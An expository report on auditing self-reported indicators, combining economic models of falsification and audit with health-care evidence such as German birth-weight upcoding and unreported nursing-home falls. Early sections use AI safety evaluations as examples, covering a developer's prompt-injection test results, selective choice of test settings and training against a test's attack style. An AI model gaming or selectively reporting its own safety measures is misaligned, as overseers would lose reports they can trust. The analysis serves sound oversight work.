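# Optimal auditing of self-reported indicators that are costly to falsify

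## What is a self-reported indicator, and when does falsifying it pay?

A self-reported indicator is one measured by the organisation it is used to judge. For example, a hospital counts how many of its patients develop a bloodstream infection from a central line, a tube that delivers drugs into a large vein, and reports the rate to the body that funds or licenses it. Similarly, the AI developer Anthropic tested how often hidden instructions on a web page could hijack its model Claude Opus 5 while it operated a browser. The attacks succeeded in zero percent of cases across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which took the number from Anthropic's own safety document.

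Figures of this kind are self-reported indicators. The *indicator* is the reported figure on which payment, permission or reputation depends. The *reporting party* is the hospital or the developer, and the *overseer* is the purchaser, regulator or other body that acts on the report and sets rewards, audits and penalties. The arrangement is common because the reporting party already holds the patient records or the model, and anyone else would have to pay for access. But a reporting party that gains from a good figure can improve the figure without improving the underlying performance. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, at first in company profits and insurance claims.

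### Falsification and its neighbours

*Falsification* means making the reported figure differ from the true one without changing true performance. A ward manager falsifies a figure by attributing an infection to pneumonia when they know it came from the line. A developer does the same by logging a successful attack as a failed one.

Selective measurement is harder to identify, since every number in the report may be correct. Doctors who send fewer blood samples to the laboratory will find fewer infections. An AI developer can likewise choose the setting in which it tests a model. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where safety instructions precede each conversation, than through the programming interface without those instructions. If a developer published only the better result, that result would be accurate, but readers who assumed it held in both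 settings would be wrong. The choice of test also matters. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, also described by The Decoder, attackers got through to Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, and both this figure and the zero from the browser test can be accurate.

An organization can also put real effort into improving an indicator without benefiting anyone. A hospital can take blood samples from every arriving patient to date infections to before admission, and a developer can train its model against the exact style of attack used in its test. The measured result really does improve, so an auditor who repeats the measurement gets the same good number. The boundary with useful effort is blurry, because developers also train against attacks to make models safer. The difference depends on how far the improvement carries over to attacks outside the test.

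Honest mistakes are a separate matter again. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) revised its published results for the model GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. An error of that sort does not grow when the reward for a good figure grows, whereas falsification does. (A party may look less hard for errors that flatter it, so the separation is not perfect.)

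### Two traditions

Economists model falsified reports in two ways, which start from opposite assumptions about what is costly. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) presents them as the two main approaches to fraud by policyholders.

Models of *costly state verification* assume that lying is free but checking a report uses up resources. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two people who want to share a risk, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can learn only through an audit. The audit reveals the true amount without error. The payment must be the same for all incomes that the contract leaves unaudited, because the informed party would otherwise always make the claim with the smallest payment. The best contract with non-random audits therefore sets a fixed payment when income is high and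 requires an audit when income is low and the party asks to pay less. Townsend noted that this closely resembles a bond, which pays a fixed amount unless the firm goes bankrupt, or an insurance policy with a deductible.

Townsend's result calls for auditing every claim of a bad outcome, but he also gave an example in which random audits leave both sides at least as well off at lower cost. If the threat of an audit keeps people honest, not every such claim needs to be audited. *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad* (Menichini and Simmons, 2008) recounts how theorists took this up in the 1980s and found that random audits are generally better when the overseer can fix its audit plan in advance and keep to it. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) still describes costly state verification as the dominant approach to auditing.

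Models of *costly state falsification* have no auditor, so the only defence is the shape of the contract. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, assumed that the outcome is public but that one party can spend resources to disguise it. Among contracts that induce no falsification, the best one has a payment that stays flat over low outcomes and then rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of outcome, which reduces the gain from disguising the outcome. The best contract overall may allow some falsification, presumably because eliminating it entirely would sacrifice too much of the contract's purpose.

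In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, Crocker and Tennyson (2002) applied the idea to liability claims that claimants can exaggerate in ways no later audit will expose. Auditing therefore doesn't deter exaggeration, and the insurer does best by underpaying claims at the margin. In *Performance Indicators for Quality with Costly Falsification*, Kuhn and Siciliani (2009) applied it to health care, where a purchaser pays for measured quality and a provider can manipulate the measure at a cost.

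For most real indicators, an overseer has to consider both how hard it is to lie and how well an audit can detect the lie. To misfile an infection, somebody has to write notes that support the other diagnosis, and colleagues may object, so lying takes effort and carries risk even without an audit. An auditor can also read the chart and laboratory results, at some expense and with some chance of missing the problem. Similarly, a developer's test logs take work to doctor convincingly, and an outsider with access could compare them with a fresh run. An overseer who ignored the difficulty of lying would tend to overestimate how much auditing it needs, while one who ignored auditing would weaken rewards more than necessary.

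*Hardball and the soft touch* models insurance in which the insurer can pay to verify losses and policyholders can spend money on evasion that makes verification more expensive. The best contract in this model overpays losses that are easy to verify, to reduce the incentive to evade.

### The reporting party's problem

The model below combines both kinds of cost in one expression. It is this report's own illustration, much simpler than the published models, and its numbers do not describe any actual hospital or developer.

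The reporting party chooses two things: true effort *e*, measured so that one unit of effort produces one unit of true performance, and an amount of falsification *m*, which cannot be negative. It reports the sum, *e* + *m*, and the overseer sees only that sum unless there is an audit. Higher means better here, so for infections or successful attacks one would turn the scale round. The party picks *e* and *m* to make the following as large as possible:

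b(e + m) − e²/2 − km²/2 − a·d·f·m

The first term, the *indicator weight* *b*, is the party's reward per unit of reported performance, which may be money, permission or reputation. The reward is the same for true and false units because the overseer cannot tell them apart.

The next term, *e*²/2, is the cost of effort. Squaring *e* makes each additional unit of effort harder than the last, and the half only simplifies the algebra.

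The *falsification cost*, *km*²/2, is what it costs to falsify apart from any penalty, including staff time, invented paperwork and the awkwardness of asking a colleague to go along. *k* sets how fast this cost rises. It is low where records are loose and one person controls them, and high where several independent systems would all have to agree.

The expected penalty depends on three quantities. *Audit intensity* *a* is the probability that an auditor examines the report, *detection probability* *d* is the probability that an audit finds falsification when it is present, and *f* is the penalty per unit of falsification. The *effective sanction* *x* is the product *d·f*. The party takes *a* as given, which assumes that it believes the overseer will carry out the announced audits.

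No term mixes *e* with *m*, so the party can settle each choice separately. One more unit of effort brings in *b* and costs *e* at the margin. Effort is worth raising as long as *b* exceeds *e*, and the party stops at

e = b.

One more unit of falsification also brings in *b*. It costs *km* at the margin, plus an expected penalty of *a·d·f*. Setting *b* equal to *km* + *a·d·f* and rearranging gives

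m = (b − a·d·f)/k,

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose *b* = 1, *k* = 2, *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 4, so the effective sanction is 2, and the overseer audits one report in five. The expected penalty per false unit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4. The party puts in effort of 1, adds (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 false units, and reports 1.3. The false units earn it 0.3 in reward but cost 0.09 to produce and 0.12 in expected penalties, which leaves a profit of 0.09 over an honest report. The table continues this example, changing one thing at a time.

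| Case | True effort *e* | Falsification *m* | Reported figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Audits of one report in five | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Audits of one report in two | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One in five, *k* doubled to 4 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| One in five, *b* doubled to 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.80 |

Falsification stops once *a·x* reaches *b*, which here happens when the overseer audits one report in two. Below that rate, some falsification pays however large *k* is, because *m*² is tiny when *m* is tiny. This result depends on the assumption that the cost is quadratic, and it may be too pessimistic. If falsification also had a fixed cost per unit, such as a payment to a clerk for each altered record, that amount would be added to *a·d·f* in the formula, and nobody would falsify even without audits if the reward were weak enough.

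Audits do not change true effort in this model. Effort is 1 in each of the first four rows, and the audits only bring the report closer to it. They can still help patients or users indirectly, because an overseer who trusts the report can offer a larger *b*, which increases effort. Raising *b* without more auditing increases falsification as well as effort. In the last row, doubling *b* doubles effort but raises falsification from 0.3 to 0.8.

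An overseer who knew all these numbers could subtract 0.3 from every report, but parties differ, and the overseer seldom knows how. Two hospitals with the same true performance, one with *k* = 2 and the other with *k* = 4, would report 1.30 and 1.15 under the same audits. A league table would rank the hospital whose records are easier to falsify above the other.

Selective measurement and useless effort also roughly fit the expression. Both behave like *m* because they are costly and raise the reported figure without raising what the overseer cares about. But an auditor who only checks the figure against the records finds nothing wrong, so *d* is close to zero. The penalty term then nearly vanishes, and *m* is about *b/k* whatever the audit intensity. The overseer can still lower *b*, raise *k* with a measure that is harder to game, or specify in advance what has to be measured and how, so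 that an auditor can detect departures.

The model also holds *d* fixed. This assumption can fail, as in the insurance model with evasion, because a party that expects an audit may spend money to make the auditors' work harder.

### All-or-nothing lies

The gain from falsifying an indicator often comes all at once, when the figure crosses a threshold. A hospital, for example, may get a bonus only if it meets a target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its pace of development. Here the important question is whether the figure is above or below 2, and the low figure is the convenient one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi objected when Anthropic later judged that another model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. He cited an estimate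 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, although for a different internal model. The dispute is about judgement and is not evidence of falsification, but it shows how much can depend on a small change in a figure near a threshold.

For such cases a simpler rule will do. Let a lie bring a gain *G* and cost nothing to tell, and let *F* be a lump-sum penalty for anyone the auditor catches. The expected penalty is the chance of an audit, times the chance that the audit finds the lie, times the penalty. The threat deters the lie when

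a·d·F ≥ G.

Suppose a hospital would gain $100,000 by misreporting, an audit has an even chance of exposing it, and the penalty is $1 million. The overseer then has to audit at least one report in five to make misreporting unprofitable, since 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million is $100,000. The rule assumes that a hospital caught misreporting keeps the bonus and pays the penalty. If it also has to return the bonus, the condition becomes *a·d·*(*F* + *G*) ≥ *G*, and auditing a little over 18 percent of reports is enough.

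More frequent audits can substitute for harsher penalties, and vice versa. Brzustowski and Erlanson point to earlier models of deterrence that also stress the joint role of the two. Townsend considered the case where penalties have no limit. The probability of an audit can then fall almost to zero, and the contract comes arbitrarily close to what costless checking would achieve. It can't match that outcome exactly, because nothing discourages cheating if the probability is zero. Real penalties are limited, if only because a regulator will hesitate to bankrupt the only hospital in a district.

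Even auditing every report won't deter a lie if each audit is too unlikely to detect it. If the audit in the example had a one in ten chance of exposing the lie, the overseer would have to audit every report. At one in twenty, the lie would be worth telling even if every report were audited, and only a heavier penalty, a smaller bonus or a better auditor would deter it.

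## How do hospitals misreport activity and quality?

Hospitals report two kinds of figures that others act on. Activity figures record which patients a hospital treated and for what, and they determine how much an insurer pays. Quality indicators record how well the patients fared. Researchers know more about misreporting in the activity figures, probably because they can see from the published tariff what a false entry is worth, and because the payer keeps a record of every claim.

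### Payment by diagnosis group

In 1983 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, stopped paying hospitals for each service and began paying a flat amount per stay. The amount depends on the patient's *diagnosis-related group* (DRG), a set of diagnoses or procedures that cost about the same to treat. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) describes the calculation. Each group has a weight that reflects the average resources such patients need, and Medicare multiplies this weight by the hospital's base rate, which in 2008 ranged from about $3,000 to $7,500 depending on local costs. The main diagnosis or procedure puts the patient in a broad group. Secondary diagnoses, such as kidney failure, can move the stay into a better-paid version of that group, "with complications" or "with major complications".

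Paying hospitals a flat amount encourages them to treat patients cheaply, as intended, but also to describe patients as sicker than they are. *Upcoding* means recording a diagnosis or other characteristic that puts the patient in a better-paid group.

Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, distinguish several forms of upcoding. The coder, who turns medical notes into billing codes, may add a real condition that the hospital used to leave out, which is legal. Swapping the main and secondary diagnoses is "semi-legal", and adding a condition that appears nowhere in the notes is illegal. An auditor who reads the notes can in principle catch the swapped diagnoses and the invented condition. But if a doctor or nurse falsifies the notes, the bill matches them and the detection probability *d* drops close to zero.

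### Birth weights in Germany

German maternity staff have had a reason to falsify birth weights since 2003, when payment by diagnosis group replaced payment per day in newborn care. The payment depends partly on birth weight, and it jumps at eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams. In 2010, hospitals received an average of about €27,200 for a surviving baby recorded at 1,499 grams and about €13,800 for one recorded at 1,500 grams. Nobody can check the entry later, because newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days.

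Jürges and Köberlein examined the recorded weights of about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. If hospitals record weights honestly, the numbers of babies just above and just below a threshold should be similar. In 2008, German hospitals recorded 742 babies between 1,480 and 1,499 grams but 65 between 1,500 and 1,519. Jürges and Köberlein fitted a smooth curve to the whole distribution of weights and estimated how many more babies were recorded in the 30 grams below each threshold than the curve predicted. The excess was 12,133 babies between 2003 and 2010, worth €114 million to the hospitals. It rose from 562 babies in 2003, when taking part in the new system was still voluntary, to 2,012 in 2010.

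More accurate weighing could also have moved some babies below a threshold, because midwives often used to round to the nearest 50 or 100 grams, and a baby rounded to exactly 1,500 grams counts as above the threshold. But better scales should have the same effect at every round number, and the authors found no change after 2003 at 700, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,700 grams, where the payment stays the same. They also found no change among stillborn babies, whose weight does not affect what the hospital receives. It's hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits both comparisons.

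Upcoding was also more common where the payment step was larger, though this evidence is weaker. Across the five thresholds from 1,000 grams upwards, each additional €1,000 of payment was associated with 5 to 6 percentage points more upcoding. Below 1,000 grams there was no relation. Within the same five thresholds over time, as their prices changed, the effect shrank to between 1 and 2 points and was only marginally significant. The thresholds also differ in ways other than price. The 1,000 and 1,500 gram thresholds are easy to remember and mark medical categories, while the 875 gram threshold had the fewest false entries.

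The evidence on who upcoded is stronger. The share of upcoded babies was 25 percentage points higher when a specialist in newborn care was present before the birth, a sign that the hospital would treat the baby itself and collect the payment. Hospitals that transfer such babies gain nothing from reporting a lower weight.

Jürges and Köberlein argue that, with almost no chance of detection, only personal and professional ethics kept staff from falsifying the weight of every baby they could. Of two babies with the same weight, the one born earlier in pregnancy usually needs a longer stay and costs more to treat. The hospital bears that cost whichever weight it records, so a hospital that cared only about money would have ignored the difference. Staff instead falsified weights more often for the babies born earlier in pregnancy. Jürges and Köberlein conclude that staff found it easier to record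 a false weight when the extra money roughly matched the cost of the care that the baby would need.

Staff did respond to money in another way, by seldom falsifying the weights of babies who were in critical condition five minutes after birth. More than half of these babies died within a week. The hospital receives a flat €3,037 for a baby who dies in the first few days, whatever the baby's weight, so a false entry would probably have earned nothing.

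In the illustrative model, each hospital has a single value of *k*, but the German results suggest that the cost of falsifying varies from patient to patient, depending on whether the person filling in the chart can justify the entry to themselves. The cost also depends on how far the entry is from the truth. Almost all the extra babies were recorded within 20 grams below a threshold, where a false entry earns the full increase in payment and is unlikely to stand out when staff next weigh the baby.

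Payment for newborn care also has a threshold at 120 hours of artificial ventilation. For some babies, one more hour adds about €20,000 to what the hospital receives. A hospital that keeps a baby on the ventilator for that hour to reach the threshold reports the hours accurately but raises the baby's risk of infection. Falsifying a baby's weight is dishonest and costs the insurer money, but it may harm the baby less than the extra ventilation.

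### Recoding in France and Italy

A baby has one true weight, so a cluster of recorded weights just below a threshold is suspicious in itself. Diagnoses are harder to judge because hospitals often leave real conditions out of the bill. *From downcoding to upcoding* (Milcent, 2019) studies a French reform that gave hospitals a reason to report more of these conditions. In 2009, France expanded its classification from about 800 groups to 2,200, mainly by adding four levels of severity that depend on the patient's diagnoses, not the treatment.

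Reforms of this kind are usually hard to study because the groups before and after them do not match. But the French health statistics agency had run its older records through the 2009 software, so Milcent could compare 145 million stays from 2006 to 2011 on one scale, including stays that hospitals had coded before the scale affected their income. The share of stays at the lowest severity was already falling, and it fell faster after the reform. Adjusted for the type of illness and each hospital's own trend, the chance that a stay would be coded at the lowest level was about 2.1 percent lower after the reform.

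She estimated that this recoding was worth roughly €560 million a year, or 1.4 percent of the national budget for such care. The recoding moved money between hospitals rather than adding to what the French state paid, because parliament fixes the total in advance and the price of every stay falls when hospitals claim more. For-profit hospitals changed their coding the most, while public hospitals without a research role changed it the least and lost about €38 million.

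Milcent calls this change upcoding, but she allows that hospitals may have recorded too little to begin with. Severity depends only on diagnoses, so more complete notes could explain the change, but more intensive treatment can't. She replies that all hospitals faced similar incentives, so catching up on unrecorded diagnoses should not have differed so much between types of owner. That argument isn't conclusive, because some for-profit hospitals had bought coding software early, and such software can find forgotten conditions as well as suggest doubtful ones. It is safer to treat the €560 million as the cost of all the recoding, an unknown part of which was falsification.

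The French case shows that the cost of falsifying depends partly on staff. Managers can tell coders to aim for patient groups that bring high payments, but doctors have to write the supporting details in the chart, and French doctors earned nothing extra for doing so. Milcent suggests that civil-service employment may also have slowed the change in public hospitals. An organisation can reduce this resistance by sharing the gains with staff. Milcent mentions a former manager at the American hospital chain Columbia/HCA who said the chain rewarded its managers for upcoding.

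*Do Public Hospitals Respond to Changes in DRG Price Regulation?* (Di Giacomo, Piacenza and Siciliani, 2017) separates changes in treatment from changes in coding at Italian public hospitals after the prices for childbirth changed. It compares how behaviour changed in hospitals with large and small price changes, controlling for the mothers' characteristics. The prices had no effect on the probability of a caesarean section, but for a given method of delivery, the hospitals with the largest price change were more likely to code the patient as complicated.

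The null result on caesareans makes the coding result more informative. A caesarean requires a surgeon, an operating theatre and the mother's consent, and nobody can later hide whether it took place. Recording a complication may take only another line in the notes. Hospitals plausibly changed what was easy to change, although the study did not measure how hard either change would have been. As in France, some of the added complications may have been real.

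### Better coding or false coding?

Estimates from the United States are larger and have the same ambiguity. The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* reported a 2004 study by Dartmouth researchers on pneumonia and respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases in the best-paid groups rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals and by 23 at for-profit ones. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue* reported a more recent study, in which the research organisation RAND compared coding in 2019 with practice in 2011. After adjusting for patients' age, other illnesses and length of stay, RAND linked the change in coding to $14.6 billion of hospital payments in 2019. Such adjustments can show that coding changed more than the patients did, but not which new codes were false.

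Gowrisankaran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They define *bill inflation* as any coding that a sufficiently thorough audit would reverse, and *costly coding* as hospitals leaving out real conditions because documenting them takes time. Under either explanation, hospitals should report complicated cases more often when the price for them rises, so a response to price can't distinguish the two. They therefore looked for a situation in which accurate coding would cost the hospital money.

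One study used all Medicare claims for hospital stays from 2005 to 2009. In late 2007 Medicare tightened its rules, so a chronic disease alone usually no longer counted as a complication, and hospitals had to document something more acute. In 2006, 78 percent of patients had a complication under the old criteria, but only 40 percent would have had one under the new criteria. After the change, hospitals with electronic records increased their share of top-paid codes by 1.64 percentage points relative to hospitals without them. The increase came entirely from patients who did not have surgery. Surgeons use electronic records less than other doctors, so this fits the idea that coding is costly and that electronic records make it less so.

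A year later, Medicare began to penalise hospitals for certain conditions that patients acquire during their stay. The hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of these conditions, and so lost revenue. A hospital that used its software to inflate bills would have reported fewer. The software therefore seems mostly to have made complete coding easier.

This is good evidence about why the two groups of hospitals differed, but it wouldn't show false entries that were equally common in both. It also doesn't rule out bill inflation before the 2007 change, when larger price differences did lead to more top-paid codes.

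It is also hard to tell from reported rates alone who falsifies most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for the private insurers that report their customers' diagnoses to Medicare. In one example, 5 percent of the first insurer's customers have a condition, but it reports 10 percent. The second insurer has sicker customers, of whom 12 percent have the condition, and it reports about 14 percent. An overseer who saw only the reports would suspect the second insurer, although the first added about three times as many false diagnoses.

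The example uses the same kind of cost as the illustrative model, and the second insurer's cost is three times as high. Chang and colleagues prove that the overseer can't calculate this cost from the reported rate unless it knows the true rate. It can still rank the insurers by their willingness to falsify if it can estimate what each would have reported about the same customers. This requires that the insurers face the same payment rule and that the data capture the relevant differences between their customers.

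### Waiting times and death rates

Hospitals can distort quality indicators when they apply the definitions themselves. To shorten a recorded waiting time, for example, staff can enter a referral late, or offer an appointment at very short notice and stop the clock when the patient declines. A booking system that records the time of every change makes it riskier to falsify a date. It doesn't help much with the declined appointment, because the entry is true and an auditor would have to ask the patient how much notice the hospital gave.

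A death is hard to conceal, but a hospital can still make its death rate look better through the diagnoses it records. Because hospitals treat patients of different severity, overseers often use a *risk-adjusted* rate, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected among patients that ill. The expected number depends on diagnoses supplied by the hospital. Suppose 50 patients die and the overseer expected 50 deaths. If coders add enough conditions to raise the expected number to 55, the ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from 1 to 0.91, and the hospital appears better than average. The added conditions may also raise the hospital's payments.

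Jürges and Köberlein found that German hospitals recorded more babies than expected just below 1,000 and 1,500 grams even before 2003, when hospitals were paid per day. They suggest that hospitals may have wanted to report more cases or better survival among very small babies in the quality surveys of the time. In their later data, 11 babies in 1,000 died in their first week around 1,500 grams, compared with 17 around 1,250 grams and 5 around 2,000. Moving a baby from just above 1,500 grams to just below it therefore improves reported survival in both groups, on average, because the baby is healthier than most in the lighter group and frailer than most in the heavier one.

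### Infections

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying to treat certain infections that patients catch in hospital. It still paid if the infection was present on admission, which typically meant that staff had detected it within 48 hours. A hospital could avoid the loss by recording an infection caught there as present on admission, or by not reporting it. Either would also lower its published infection rate.

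In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati compared states rather than claims before and after the policy, because earlier claims did not record when an infection began. Some states already required detailed infection reports, with follow-up measures, and could inspect hospitals and fine them for deliberate misreporting. Hospitals in these states also scored better on most measures of care, and the authors expected them to be better at spotting infections on arrival. If all hospitals reported honestly, these hospitals should have recorded more infections as present on admission and fewer as acquired in the hospital. The reported rates contradicted this expectation in ways that the authors consider strongly suggestive of upcoding.

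They estimated that patients had caught the infection in hospital in more than 10,000 (18.5 percent) of the nearly 60,000 claims paid each year for infections reported as present on admission. Medicare paid about $200 million for these misreported infections. For this estimate, they assumed that patients in the lax states had no unrecorded differences from other patients that made infections more likely. Without this assumption, they can conclude only that hospitals in lax states either marked too many infections as present on admission or reported too few of their own.

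Direct checks of medical records have given conflicting results about how common misreporting is. Bastani and colleagues describe a review of 80 records at the University of Michigan that found both kinds of misreporting were widespread. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates the US health department's programmes, reviewed a few hundred records from across the country and found very little misreporting. Infections are rare, so samples this small can easily give different results.

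Detailed reporting seems to discourage misreporting. Claims Journal's *Study Finds Hospitals Skirt Penalties When Patients Get Sick* (2016) noted that hospitals showed much less evidence of upcoding in states that asked for the patient's identity, the effect of the infection and its root cause. To file a false report in those states, a hospital has to invent an explanation for a named patient. But those states could also inspect and fine hospitals, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that threat from the effect of the extra work of lying.

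A wrong date isn't necessarily a lie, either. Some researchers blame poor communication between nurses and coders, and Bastani and colleagues don't settle whether the errors are intentional. Poor record-keeping may reconcile their findings with those of Gowrisankaran and colleagues, who found that hospitals reported more of their own infections when they had electronic records. If a coder who finds no clear date tends to choose the answer that Medicare pays for, the hospital earns money from bad records without anyone deciding to cheat, and it has little reason to improve them.

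### Falls in nursing homes

Investigators can count missing reports directly when a second organisation has recorded the same events. American nursing homes must report any fall that causes major injury in their standard assessments of residents, and Medicare's agency publishes each home's rate online for people choosing a home. If a resident goes to hospital after a fall, the hospital's bill to Medicare describes the injury. OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared the two sources for the year to June 2023. Hospital bills showed 42,236 such falls, and the homes had failed to report 18,369 of them. OIG (2026) recalls that, in an earlier check on home care patients, providers had failed to report 55 percent of such falls accurately.

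The omissions distorted the published comparison. Homes with the lowest published fall rates (2 percent or less) had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that appeared in the bills, while homes with rates of 5 percent or more had left out about a third. One large home in New York reported 3 of its 13 serious falls. It had a published rate of 1.3 percent, compared with a national average of 3.4 percent, and the top rating of five stars.

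OIG did not determine why the homes left falls out. The link between low rates and missing reports doesn't establish a motive, because a home that forgets falls at random will also publish a low rate. The difference by ownership suggests that incentives played a part, since for-profit homes left out 45 percent of falls, non-profit homes 39 percent and government homes 33 percent. The difference by length of stay is evidence against deliberate concealment. Homes left out 27 percent of falls among long-stay residents and 54 percent among short-stay ones, although only the long-stay rate counts towards the star rating. Concealment could still explain this if falls among well-known residents are much harder to hide. Ignorance probably accounts for part of the gap, since a home may not learn how serious an injury was until after the resident has left, though it must then correct its report.

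Whatever the motive, leaving a fall out of an assessment takes almost no effort. Nobody has to invent a document or persuade a doctor to sign one, and state inspectors check the assessments of only a sample of residents. The home does not control the hospital bill, so in principle an auditor who compares it with the assessment has a high probability *d* of detecting the omission. But the comparison deters omissions only if homes expect somebody to make it. Medicare's agency agreed with OIG that it should improve the accuracy of the fall reports. The recommendation is still open, with the next update due in January 2027.

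## How much auditing is worth its cost?

Comparing two sets of records on a computer is cheap, but most audits need trained people to spend days reading charts or repeating tests. An overseer can easily spend more on exposing false figures than those figures cost anyone. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay on law enforcement first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. His answer was the numbers that minimise the total loss, counting both the harm offenders do and the cost of catching them.

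### The overseer's problem

The illustrative model, which is this report's own and not a published result, gives a simple version of that calculation. The overseer chooses the audit intensity *a*, knowing that the reporting party will falsify by *m* = (*b* − *a·x*)/*k*, where *x* is the effective sanction, *d·f*. Assume for now that the indicator weight *b* is fixed and that the overseer keeps to the audit intensity it announces. It wants to make this sum as small as possible:

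km²/2 + hm + c·a

The first term is what the party spends on falsifying. It counts as a loss because staff hours spent inventing paperwork benefit nobody. In the second term, *h* is the harm from each unit of overstatement, for example to patients who choose a worse hospital because its figures looked better. Auditing one report costs *c*, so the expected cost of auditing is *c·a*. True effort doesn't appear because audits don't change it in this model.

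Fines don't appear either, because they transfer money from the hospital to the overseer. Becker likewise puts the cost of fines to society at about zero, apart from the expense of collecting them, whereas a prison sentence uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's time. The reward that a hospital collects for false units is also a transfer, although a purchaser worried about its own budget may want to include the overpayment in *h*.

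To find the best audit intensity, consider a small increase in *a*. The party's formula for *m* implies that falsification falls by *x/k* for each unit of *a*. Each false unit avoided saves *km* in wasted resources, at the margin, and *h* in harm. More auditing is worthwhile as long as (*km* + *h*)·*x/k* exceeds *c*, and the overseer should stop when the two are equal. Solving that equation for *m* gives the falsification that remains:

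m* = c/x − h/k.

Substituting this into the party's formula and solving for *a* gives the audit intensity that produces it:

a* = (b + h − ck/x)/x.

The reward *b* raises the audit intensity but drops out of *m\**, because the overseer responds to a stronger temptation with more audits.

These formulas hold only between two limits. Falsification stops altogether at *a* = *b/x*. Just before that point the party falsifies so little that it spends almost nothing on doing so, and removing the last false unit saves only the harm *h*. This is still worth the cost of the audits if *ck* ≤ *hx*, and the overseer should then audit up to full deterrence. (It can do so only if *b/x* is no more than 1, since it can't audit a report with a probability above 1.)

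A party that faces no audits falsifies until *km* equals *b*. The first few audits therefore save *b* + *h* for each false unit they prevent. If this saving does not exceed the cost of those audits, which happens when *b* + *h* ≤ *ck/x*, the overseer should not audit.

### Who should face the most audits?

Suppose *b* = 1, *h* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *x* = 1. The value of *x* would be 1 if, for example, an audit had an even chance of finding falsification and the penalty were 2 per false unit. These numbers are invented, and they make audits expensive. The table shows the best audit intensity for four parties that differ only in how fast the cost of falsifying rises. The last column gives the loss if the overseer never audits.

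| *k* | Audit intensity | Falsification | Total loss | Loss without audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The overseer should audit every report from the party whose records are easiest to falsify and none from the party whose records are hardest. For the parties in between, it should accept some falsification. Preventing all falsification would require auditing every report, at a cost of 0.80 in every row. For the party with *k* = 1.5, that is worse than never auditing.

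Falsification rises from 0 to 0.47 over the first three rows, even though falsifying becomes more expensive, because the overseer audits less. When *k* is high, the party already falsifies little and responds less to the threat of a penalty, so each audit prevents less falsification and fewer audits are worth their cost.

The overseer's loss still falls as *k* rises. If the party's *k* rises from 1 to 1.5 while the overseer keeps auditing 70 percent of its reports, falsification drops from 0.30 to 0.20 and the loss from 0.76 to 0.69. If the overseer then cuts its audits to 30 percent, it saves 0.32 in audit costs while the extra falsification does about 0.27 of damage, so the loss falls again to 0.64. The overseer makes this cut only because it lowers the loss, so a higher *k* can't leave the overseer worse off. Once audits have stopped, at a *k* of about 1.9 in this example, any further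 rise in *k* also reduces falsification.

Better record-keeping can be an improvement even if it leads to fewer audits and more falsification. An overseer who judged its audit programme by the amount of falsification left would therefore be misled.

The intermediate audit intensities depend on counting the party's own spending on falsification as a loss. Someone could reasonably object that a regulator has no duty to spare cheats their expenses. If the overseer leaves this term out, each additional audit prevents the same amount of harm, so the best policy is full deterrence if *ck* is less than *hx* and no audits if it is more. The party with *k* = 1 would then face no audits instead of a 70 percent chance of one. Intermediate intensities return if large overstatements do more than proportionate harm, which seems likely for many indicators. For example, a hospital that reports slightly less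 than its true infection rate may mislead nobody, but one that reports half the true rate may attract patients who should have gone elsewhere.

The formulas fit some of the health-care cases. Nobody could check German birth weights later, so *x* was close to zero and *ck/x* was very large. Paying auditors to read the charts would have been a waste. Falls in American nursing homes are easy to leave out of reports and cheap to find in hospital bills, so *k* and *c* are both low. That favours checking every home, provided that the penalty for leaving out falls is large enough to matter to the home.

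### Large fines in place of audits

Audits use up resources and fines do not, which is a reason to audit rarely and fine heavily. Becker made this argument for offenders who care only about the expected penalty. If the authorities halve the probability of conviction and double the fine, the expected penalty stays the same and so do the offences, but policing costs less. The authorities can repeat this step, so Becker concluded that the loss to society is smallest when the probability is close to zero and the fine is high enough to keep the expected penalty at the right level.

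The conclusion also holds for offenders who dislike risk, since a small chance of a ruinous fine deters them more than a certain fine with the same expected value. It fails for people who like risk, because they respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Becker thought this described serious crime in the United States, where early estimates found that conviction rates usually had a larger effect than sentences. A hospital's finance department seems less likely to behave this way.

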